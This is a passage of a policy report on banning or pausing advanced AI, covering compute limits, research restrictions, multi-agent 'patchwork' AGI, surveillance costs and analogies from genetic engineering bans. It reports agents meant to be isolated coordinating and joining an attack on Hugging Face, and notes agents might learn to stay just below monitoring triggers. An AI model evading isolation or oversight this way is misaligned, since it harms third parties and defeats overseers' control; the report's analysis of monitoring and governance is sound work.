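Longer computation can greatly improve a model's results. Suppose a model solves a certain research problem in 2 percent of its attempts. A tester who tried it five times would probably record a failure. But if somebody ran it 100 times, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. This works only if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason and somebody can reliably recognise a correct answer. People have good ways of checking mathematical proofs and much computer code, but not most business decisions.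 Many experiments in AI research are easy to check, because a program can score the result.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) predicts that a coordination layer, meaning scaffolding software that checks and keeps track of a model's work, would close most of a gap in models' causal reasoning without changing the models themselves. On a test called CausalT5k, leading models get safety scores of at least 96 percent on questions about observed facts, but between 20 and 75 percent on questions about what would have happened in different circumstances. The gap is wider for more capable models, and the paper predicts that larger models and more training in reasoning will not by themselves bring it below ten points. It cites some early results in favour, but the predictions are unproven and concern one type of reasoning. If they are right, tests of a model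 on its own could seriously understate what people will later do with it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that programmers usually design scaffolding for a particular field and build in knowledge of that field, which can make the system worse at everything else. This is a reason to expect less from any single piece of scaffolding. A model with excellent scaffolding for tax returns is not much closer to human ability across most tasks.

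Under a ban, whoever wrote the software or supplied the tools would be responsible. But thousands of programmers do this for ordinary products, and few would have reason to think they were close to breaking the law. A limit on training compute would miss their work, because they do no training. For example, S. 2938, the Senate bill on evaluating dangerous systems, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. A model trained with less compute would stay outside that category however much its users improved it, unless Congress approved a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy.

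A limit on chips would help more, since longer computation needs hardware too. Suppose each attempt at the research problem took an hour on eight H100s. A group with the permitted 16 chips could make 100 attempts in about two days. If the model succeeded only once in 5,000 attempts, the group would need 10,000 attempts for about the same chance of success, which would take seven months. A large data centre could finish them in a day, and the MIRI draft would allow this, although inspectors would be present.

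A ban might at first encourage this kind of improvement, because programmers who could no longer wait for a better model would have more reason to get everything they could out of the old ones. The models that exist when a ban begins create an overhang, meaning unused capacity that allows a sudden jump in capability later. Nobody knows how large it is. Under legal development, companies would use up some of the overhang, but they would also keep adding to it by training stronger models.

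### Many limited systems working together

AGI might first appear in a group of AI systems, none of which has general ability by itself. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler had similarly argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many specialised AI services than from one all-purpose machine.

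The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of existing models, which can reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make a silly mistake on an easy one. Developers turn these models into agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and give them different tools and scaffolding, so the agents become good at different things. The best general model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses prefer something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market with a great many specialised agents.

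The agents then have to find each other and cooperate. Companies have already published standard protocols for this, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. An orchestrator agent can divide a job among the others. In the paper's example, one agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and the orchestrator writes the financial report. As the group takes on more kinds of work, it may eventually be able to do everything people routinely do. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator. The group might not need an orchestrator if agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly. People could also take part by doing narrow or physical tasks, as long as the agents set the goals.

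Each step is plausible, but Tomašev and colleagues present the whole sequence as a hypothesis about a future network and have not tested it. Producing a financial report is far from having general intelligence. Errors also accumulate when agents work together. If ten agents each do their part correctly 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60 percent of the time, unless some agents catch the others' mistakes. The cost argument also weakens as general models get cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper, but a small saving may not be worth the trouble of connecting them. They accept that high costs of deploying agents would keep the network sparse and delay any general ability.

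One case of unplanned collective behaviour is already well documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and how about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone, and one agent assigned work to many others. The case makes the patchwork hypothesis harder to dismiss as pure speculation about how agents might cooperate, but it is not evidence of strong AI, since the agents were working on a narrow set of computer-security tasks.

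A patchwork AGI might also be hard to recognise, because no company would announce it and there might be no clear moment when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Monitors could also look for clusters of agents that stay in close contact for a long time. The exact triggers for an investigation would have to stay secret, or the agents might learn to keep just below them.

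Testing every agent separately would not be enough. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Testing every combination is not practical either, because a company could choose more than two million teams of five from just 50 permitted agents.

A ban on training larger models would reduce the danger by keeping individual agents from getting stronger. But people could still link agents already on sale, and they would have more reason to, since they could no longer buy a better general model.

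It is less clear whether a ban would make a patchwork harder to notice. Most of the monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues want has yet to be developed, and a ban might drive away some of the people who could develop it. But Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks add costs and delays, so in a competitive market careful developers may lose business to careless ones. Keeping development legal would therefore not guarantee good monitoring either, unless governments required it.

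### A freight company

Suppose a freight company buys five AI agents, each legal under the ban, to reduce the number of trucks it runs empty. One forecasts demand, one plans routes, one writes code to connect the software in different warehouses, one searches technical papers for better planning methods, and one divides the work among the others. After a few months the agents begin to improve the forecasts by themselves. They find published methods, write the code for them, test them on last year's deliveries and keep the ones that work. An engineer then discovers that the five agents can also improve other companies' AI models, about as well as a small team of researchers can.

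This would not be superintelligence under the definition that Sanders and Casar issued on 23 September, because the system does not exceed human performance across most domains. But their bill also prohibits any system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and whether the company has violated that prohibition depends on what counts as a system. If each agent is a separate system, none of them has the prohibited ability and the company has done nothing wrong. If the five agents are one system, the company has unknowingly possessed an illegal system since the ability appeared.

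The managers would probably not go to prison for what happened during that period, since they had no warning to ignore and so were not reckless. But if they kept the system running after the engineer reported the discovery, because it saved fuel, a prosecutor could fairly call that reckless.

This gives managers a reason not to test their agents together. A company that found a problem might have to shut down a profitable system, while one that never tested could claim ignorance for longer. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring companies to test combinations of agents and by protecting those that promptly report what they find. The department's duty to monitor leading models would help little unless officials counted the five freight agents together as a leading model.

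Casar now favours a narrower bill aimed at recursive self-improvement. Even this bill might stop the freight company from improving its forecasts, because the forecaster is one of the five agents, and when the group improves it, the system is improving part of itself. A court would have to decide whether better predictions of demand for refrigerated trucks count as self-improvement.

Compute limits handle the case even worse. Suppose each of the five agents uses a different model trained with 3 × 10²³ operations. The MIRI draft would allow each training run, with approval. The total would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the draft permits for a single run. But if the agents used copies of the same model, the total would be only 3 × 10²³, even if the group were just as capable. Adding up the training would therefore penalise the company for using different models and give a poor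 measure of what the group can do. The MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research might cover the system, but only once somebody recognised that it was doing such research.

This case is fairly easy to deal with once somebody notices it, because one company controls all five agents and has a business to protect. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the new department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. Separating the agents might remove the research ability and still leave the company with a good route planner. However, other companies may have bought the same agents, and they would learn which ones to combine from a public announcement of the discovery.

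The case becomes much harder if the agents belong to five different companies and trade services through an open marketplace. Each owner sees only its own part of the work, and nobody has decided to create the whole. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of blaming each employee. But unlike a firm, a changing group of agents may have no directors or bank account. The researchers would therefore also require every agent to have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and to deposit money that it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Governments could impose these rules with or without a ban.

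A ban that began before anyone sold agents this capable would probably have prevented the accident. A later ban would leave the five agents in use but stop the company from replacing them with stronger ones. It might also leave fewer outside researchers who would recognise what the agents were doing. The engineer could then be the only person able to raise the alarm, and to do so she would have to report her own employer for a possible crime.

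## How much control a lasting ban would need

A ban that has to cover a freight company's route planner already reaches far into ordinary business, and critics expect it to reach further every year as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. While it needs many thousands, governments can watch a few hundred large data centres. Once a hundred chips are enough, they must check premises that look like any other business. Once a home computer is enough, they must watch people's homes, unless they have controlled research well enough to keep the hardware requirement from falling that far.

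Scher and colleagues, who drafted the most detailed ban, accept this reasoning. They note that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors must monitor. The table applies this to the 16 H100-equivalents that their draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, and shows how far governments would have to lower that limit to stop small groups from gaining in ability.

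| Years after the ban begins | Limit if methods improve 3 times a year | Limit if they improve 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| 1 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 2.6 |

If an ordinary gaming computer has a tenth of the capacity of an H100, the limit would fall to that level in less than five years at the faster rate and in about 28 years at the slower one. How intrusive a lasting ban becomes therefore depends on how much governments can slow research and what they must do to slow it.

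### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the general problem of dangerous technologies that become easy to use. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

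Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and they can't reliably cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

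Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, it would have had to close university departments without giving the reason, and the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess it. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informers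 and police raids.

Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack. Deterrence would not be enough, because some people don't care whether they are caught. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. The world would also need global governance strong enough to make every state police its own people and to restrain the states themselves. He suggests that governments might have to build the system before they know they need it, because building it would take years and they might have only days of warning.

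He takes no position on whether they should. A despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, and if the wrong people gained control of a world government, they might never give up power. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

As long as strong AI needs huge numbers of chips, it is not like a nuclear bomb that would be easy to make. If strong AI did become easy to make, it could be worse than such a bomb, because even well-meaning people could build a superintelligence that nobody can control, while only someone who wanted to destroy a city would set off a bomb in one.

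### A police state or a stagnant industry

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett applied Bostrom's reasoning to AI in 2023. He argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a worldwide police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

Barnett thought people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. He based this on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ in 30 years. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft allows could perform that many in two years, so on Barnett's estimate they would one day be enough. He may be too optimistic, because a child's brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and developers would need a substitute for it.

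He thought making hardware more expensive would not help for long. Even if a ban raised its price by 1,000 percent, prices that halved every two or three years would undo the increase in about a decade. He also pointed out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. He worried that the distrust created by a police state would outlast the pause, just as communist rule still influences how people vote in eastern Germany. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence was nearly that strong.

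Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that people chose not to pursue, replied that societies are more likely to muddle along than to become dystopias. He imagined telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. (It did finish some that were already under construction.) That person might have predicted a nuclear war or an Orwellian police state. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable, and the rest of society carried on.

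Heninger also disputes Barnett's assumption that costs would keep falling. He argues that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and that when regulation ruins such a place, the work usually doesn't move elsewhere. He expects that during a long pause, money and talented people would leave AI and progress in its methods would slow dramatically. His historical cases cover about 50 years, and he considers them useful evidence about a pause of 100 years but much weaker evidence about one of 1,000. He doubts that a police state would survive that long any better than ordinary regulation, since each generation has to persuade the next to keep either one.

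Heninger is persuasive about the pace of research, but nuclear power is an easier case than AI because an illegal reactor would be only a local problem. A single illegal superintelligence might be a problem for everyone, so rules that nearly everyone obeys may not be enough. His reply works best for a ban that starts early because, as he says, preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread.

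### Restricting research to spare home computers

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research so that governments don't have to monitor consumer computers. They don't know whether such monitoring is possible, and they consider it morally undesirable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but make an exception because, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts it, the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods is "catastrophe".

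The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered clusters and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and could change the definitions later. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest the restrictions might one day extend to research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Governments would then not monitor people's gaming computers but might stop companies from making better ones.

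The draft's supporters expect to have to watch few people. Scher and colleagues' working estimate is thousands or tens of thousands, which is near the low end of the possible range. They counted 2,708 contributors in the announcements and technical reports of six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Including everyone at the main chip companies would bring the number to around a million, and including everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI could bring it to tens of millions.

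Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with these researchers and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose legal work resembles the forbidden kind. A centre founded in 1994 set a friendlier precedent by keeping former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

Scher and colleagues describe their approach as non-invasive. Aaron Scher's later catalogue of options, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, official review of papers before publication, and secure offices where researchers can't bring phones. He does not recommend all of them, and he warns that governments could use some for political repression.

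Scher cites a finding that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so enforcers would have to rely heavily on people disclosing them. But he expects the law itself to discourage most of the work. He guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to between 1 and 12 percent, and the limit in the table would take at least 46 years to reach a gaming computer.

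This calculation assumes that research still depends on people. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. People can copy such systems easily, and small ones can run on home computers. He therefore proposes, among other measures, that software scan users' conversations with AI systems for forbidden research. Many companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, but his proposal would make this a legal requirement on every monitored chip, and inspectors would check that nobody was exempt. The scanning would affect everyone who uses an AI service, rather than tens of thousands of researchers, and it would still miss a capable model running on a home computer.

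The critics' argument is strongest if governments let AI become good at research before imposing a ban, because enforcing the ban may then require much of the surveillance that the research restrictions were supposed to avoid. Scher would prefer to prevent the development of such systems or, failing that, their spread.

### Published results and nuclear secrecy

A research ban cannot withdraw published research. If nuclear weapons were so easy to make that knowing one idea was enough, this would defeat a ban. It is less serious for AI as long as the published methods are not enough to build strong AI on a small cluster. Enforcers would then have to prevent further discoveries, and a ban on publishing would make it harder for people working in secret to build on one another's results. But no authority could recall a decisive method if somebody posted it anonymously.

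Nuclear secrecy gives a rough idea of how long such rules can delay a technology. Szilard and others began withholding papers in 1940, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that scientists had freely published the discoveries behind the bomb over the preceding decades. Under the "born secret" rule in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anybody produced it, unless officials released it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. According to Bostrom, spies helped, but Soviet scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks key ideas about AI would leak even under security like that of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory.

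Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably explains more of this than secrecy does. The equivalent for AI is the difficulty of getting chips, so restrictions on research are unlikely to work for long without limits on hardware.

The law is also unsettled. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech. AI is more like cryptography than like bombs, since it too consists largely of mathematics and software. American officials placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents, and export rules treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, but every smartphone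 now has strong encryption.

If restrictions on research worked perfectly, the limit of 16 chips could stay where it is, and enforcement would be no more intrusive in the fortieth year than in the first. In practice, some progress would still occur, and governments would have to lower the limit from time to time. Scher and colleagues already mention eight chips as a possible revision. The need for control therefore grows with the progress that enforcers fail to prevent, whether gradual or sudden, and not simply with time.

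### How the halt would end

The MIRI draft would last indefinitely, with a review every three years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades.

They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They might also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

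Barnett expected even a temporary pause to continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Restrictions under the MIRI draft would also tend to last, because amendments need the agreement of every member of an executive council that would start with the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other countries could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

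### Which concentration of power is worse

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the agreement's powers to monitor chips and track researchers, but argue that the present course is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to create institutions that could prevent this. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

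The reply is strong against anyone who thinks superintelligence will be controllable. MIRI's own researchers doubt that it will be, at least soon, and if it isn't, they expect the present course to risk extinction rather than dictatorship. They also compare a ban with a largely unregulated race, but a government could instead allow development while breaking up or supervising the companies. Critics of a ban would say that this carries less risk of tyranny than either a ban or an unregulated race.

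The proposed safeguards protect states better than individuals. With American and Chinese inspectors watching each other, neither government could easily take over the monitored chips for a secret project. But the inspections would do little to help a researcher whose own government falsely accused her of prohibited work because it disliked her politics. The other government would be checking that her country punished forbidden research, and might welcome the arrest.

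## What bans and moratoria did to genetic engineering

Scientists and governments have restricted parts of genetic engineering for more than fifty years, so there is some evidence of how people behave when a useful technology becomes illegal. Kurzweil cited the field to show that gradual standards work, but he relied on research that had stayed mostly legal. Bans on other parts of the field had very different results. Farmers in India and Brazil defeated bans on modified crops within a few years, while nobody is known to have broken the bans on cloning people.

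### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined the DNA of SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Other biologists worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and spread cancer. At a meeting in April 1974, a committee led by Berg decided to ask researchers everywhere to stop the experiments it considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In this report's terms, the request was for a pause, and it had no legal force.

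About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. They invited lawyers and 16 journalists, and after four days most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976, matching the precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier ones required sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained forbidden.

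No scientist is known to have deliberately broken the 1974 pause. The closest thing to a scandal came in 1977, when Axel Ullrich and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had accidentally broken the new guidelines by cloning the rat insulin gene with a carrier molecule that NIH had approved only provisionally. They said they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach had little to do with safety, since NIH fully approved the original carrier later that year.

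The guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so for a while any proposal to relax them looked like an attempt to break them. Even so, NIH loosened them quickly in the early 1980s, after the feared hazards had failed to appear, and other industrial countries did much the same. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

This is good evidence that people can write safety rules while the most worrying work is halted, but weaker evidence that they could do so throughout a halt of several decades. At least one scientist at Asilomar worried that nobody could measure the hazards without experimenting and accepting a little risk, and NIH relaxed its rules only after researchers had done years of experiments under them.

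The pause was also unusually easy to obey. It covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted less than a year, and the people it restrained mostly knew each other and depended on the same public funders. A biologist who broke it would have gained little, because he could not build a reputation on results he dared not publish. Business had only begun to take an interest, and a few years later Berg would have had to persuade investors as well as colleagues. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first large company in the field, opened in 1976.

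### Edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child followed in 2019. He had tried to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers carried the virus, but fertility clinics could already safely keep it from passing to a child, so the editing offered the girls little benefit and risked harmful mutations that they might pass on to their own children.

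Chinese rules from 2003 barred clinics from implanting genetically modified embryos, but no criminal statute specifically covered embryo editing. Investigators found that He had used a forged certificate of ethical review. The fathers had HIV, which excluded them from fertility treatment under Chinese rules, so he had other men give blood in their place. Some of the doctors who treated the couples didn't know that the embryos had been edited. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development and disclaimed responsibility for unintended mutations, which were the main danger.

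He therefore kept the paperwork of medical ethics but dropped most of the safeguards behind it. He did keep one real safeguard by checking the embryos' DNA before implanting them. But he still implanted an embryo in which only one of the two copies of the gene had changed, which would have given the child little or no protection even if everything else had gone well.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. The authorities acted only after the twins' birth had become public, partly through He's own actions. He had entered the trial in a public registry, where a journalist found it, and he was about to present the work at a conference in Hong Kong. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans or the pregnancy months earlier. None of them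 raised the alarm publicly, although Joy had hoped that scientists would report colleagues who pursued forbidden work.

Nobody has verified another such birth since 2019, but the ban now faces organised commercial opposition. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other bodies in the field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that about 100 people, including investors, scientists and company executives, met in Berkeley the following month to discuss genetically modifying embryos. It also reports that three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. Preventive raised about $30 million, some of it from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026).

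Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics. In September NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) described the company's laboratory in New York, where scientists take stem cells from embryos that carry inherited diseases and test ways of correcting the mutations. This is legal in the United States as long as nobody starts a pregnancy. Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider trials that would involve a pregnancy, and Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to change the law. Origin Genomics has promised to work only in the United States, under independent ethical review.

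Such promises are hard to judge until companies could make money by breaking them. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks the companies really want to improve babies rather than cure them. Tie denies this about her own company. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser laws. The procedure might be cheap enough for that. Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024, before he co-founded Preventive, that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

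Kurzweil's argument leaves out a benefit of the delay. While edited pregnancies were off limits, scientists developed more accurate editing methods than the one He Jiankui used, mostly to treat existing patients. If governments eventually allow edited babies, the first legal ones will probably be safer than they would have been in 2018. Scientists could develop these methods because the ban covered only one use of the technology and not related research.

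### Cotton in India

Bt cotton contains a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton. India prohibits the sale of any genetically modified crop until a government committee approves it. In 2001, while a joint venture of the American company Monsanto was still waiting for approval, officials discovered that farmers in the state of Gujarat were already growing Bt cotton on at least 10,000 acres. According to *Local and global elites join hands* (Shah, 2005), the seed came from an Indian company, Navbharat, which had been selling it as an ordinary hybrid for at least three years. Some of the farmers may have broken the law without knowing it.

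The committee ordered the state to burn the crop, but much of the cotton had already gone to market. In March 2002 the committee approved three of the Monsanto venture's varieties. *Whose Numbers Count?* (Herring, 2007) calls this decision largely a fait accompli. Farmers had threatened civil disobedience at a rally the day before, and two state governments had already given in to them.

Farmers kept planting illegal seed after approval because it was much cheaper. In Gujarat in 2005, Herring found approved seed on sale for 1,450 to 1,800 rupees a packet and locally bred illegal seed for 300 to 500. Seed saved from an earlier hybrid crop cost 10 rupees. By one estimate from that year, illegal Bt cotton covered twice as much land in India as approved varieties. In Gujarat, people widely claimed that illegal seed covered 60 to 80 percent of the cotton land.

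Burning fields could not have worked for long because the illegal seed multiplied so quickly. According to Shah's figures, growers used about 20,000 acres to multiply it in the 2004–05 season and got six million packets, each enough for roughly an acre. One acre of seed crop could therefore plant about 300 acres. If officials had destroyed 99 percent of the illegal cotton, growers could have used the surviving 1 percent to replant all of it within a season.

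Herring (2007), in *Stealth seeds*, concluded that modified cotton in India and modified soy in Brazil had spread beyond the reach of the institutions responsible for biosafety and patents. Farmers saved the seeds, crossed them with local varieties, repackaged them and sold them on. He thought this was better for the poor than the official alternatives because they got the technology at a price they could afford. In an essay for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, he wrote that small-scale production of new illegal hybrids took off after the government declared the seeds illegal. This is close to what Kurzweil and More predicted, except that those working underground were ordinary farmers rather than terrorists.

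Farmers who grew illegal Bt cotton seed dropped an important safeguard, the refuge, which is a patch of ordinary cotton planted nearby. An insect can usually survive on Bt cotton only if it inherits a resistance gene from both parents. If one copy of the gene in a thousand is resistant, only about one insect in a million has two resistant copies. Plenty of susceptible insects survive in a refuge and mate with the rare resistant ones, and the Bt plants then kill the offspring, which have only one resistant copy. Without a refuge, the resistant insects mostly mate with each other, and resistance spreads.

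Carrière, Brown and colleagues report in *Governing evolution* (2019) that only approved seed came with seed for a refuge. The government's tolerance of illegal seed therefore contributed to a shortage of refuges and to the rapid evolution of resistance in the pink bollworm. Scientists first observed this resistance in Gujarat in 2009. But informal seed doesn't always have this effect. China never required refuges, and from 2009 many farmers there switched to second-generation seed to save money. A quarter of the plants grown from it lacked the Bt gene, so they served as an accidental refuge, and resistance declined.

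The same thing is now happening in India with newer traits. Since the 2010s, farmers have been planting unapproved cotton that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Weeding an acre with glyphosate costs 750 to 850 rupees, compared with 12,000 to 15,000 by hand. The Indian Express' *Up to 30 per cent of cotton area under ‘illegal’ GM hybrids* (2026) reports an estimate that cotton with unapproved traits covered 2.6 to 2.9 million hectares in the 2025–26 season. The study behind the estimate gives this as 24 to 30 percent of India's cotton land, but it is 23 to 25 percent of the total area reported by the newspaper.

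Seed companies, which lose sales to the black market, commissioned that study. The researchers also sampled 16 districts where they already expected to find illegal cotton. Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India* rightly warns that the shares found in the samples don't apply to the whole country. It adds that a government committee recommended action against this cotton in 2018, evidently without much effect.

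The New Indian Express' *Farmers turn to illegal HTBt cotton amid rising costs and labour shortages* quotes C. D. Mayee, who heads the centre that did the study, as arguing that "stewardship is only possible when the technology is legal". He has an interest in the matter, but farmers who buy the illegal seed do lack any guarantee of quality and have no recourse when it fails. Still, his claim is too strong. Legal growers also have a reason to skimp on refuges, because each pays for his own while his neighbours share the benefit.

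### Soy in Brazil

In 1998 a Brazilian federal judge blocked the commercial growing of genetically modified soy until someone had studied its effects on the environment. In June 1999, after a brief reprieve, another judge banned its planting and sale until the government had set rules on safety and labelling (Borges, 2004, *GMO Timeline in Brazil*). Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled in the seed from Argentina, where it was legal.

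The state's new government tried to enforce the ban and declared a zone free of modified crops. *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil* (Bauer, 2006) describes how state inspectors tested 700 silos in late 1999, seized 3,588 sacks of soy (about 215 tonnes) and referred 24 producers to the police. Farmers' organisations set up roadblocks and refused to cooperate with officials, and in December the state parliament stopped the enforcement. The two sides also disagreed about how much of the state's soy was modified. The main seed producer said 30 percent, while the agriculture secretary's own tests found 4 percent.

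Public opinion did not help the inspectors. In a survey in the state capital, 70 percent of people said they would not buy modified food, but there was no support for treating farmers as criminals.

By March 2003 about 6 million of the 49 million tonnes of soy grown in Brazil were modified, according to ministry data in Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003). Estimates of the modified share of Rio Grande do Sul's crop ranged from about 80 percent, in India Environment Portal's *Seeds of trouble* (2003), to about 90 percent, from the journalist Luisa Massarani. The federal government had little choice but to permit the sale of that year's harvest. In September it also allowed farmers to replant seed they had saved, and a permanent law followed in 2005.

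The illegal growers had planted the crop without the environmental study that the courts wanted. Legalisation restored some control, because the September decree required farmers to register their commitment in a contract, keep the seed within their state, and separate and label the harvest. But this control came too late to influence whether Brazil should grow the crop at all. Massarani also reported the later discovery of smuggled maize, which worried officials more because it might cross with native varieties.

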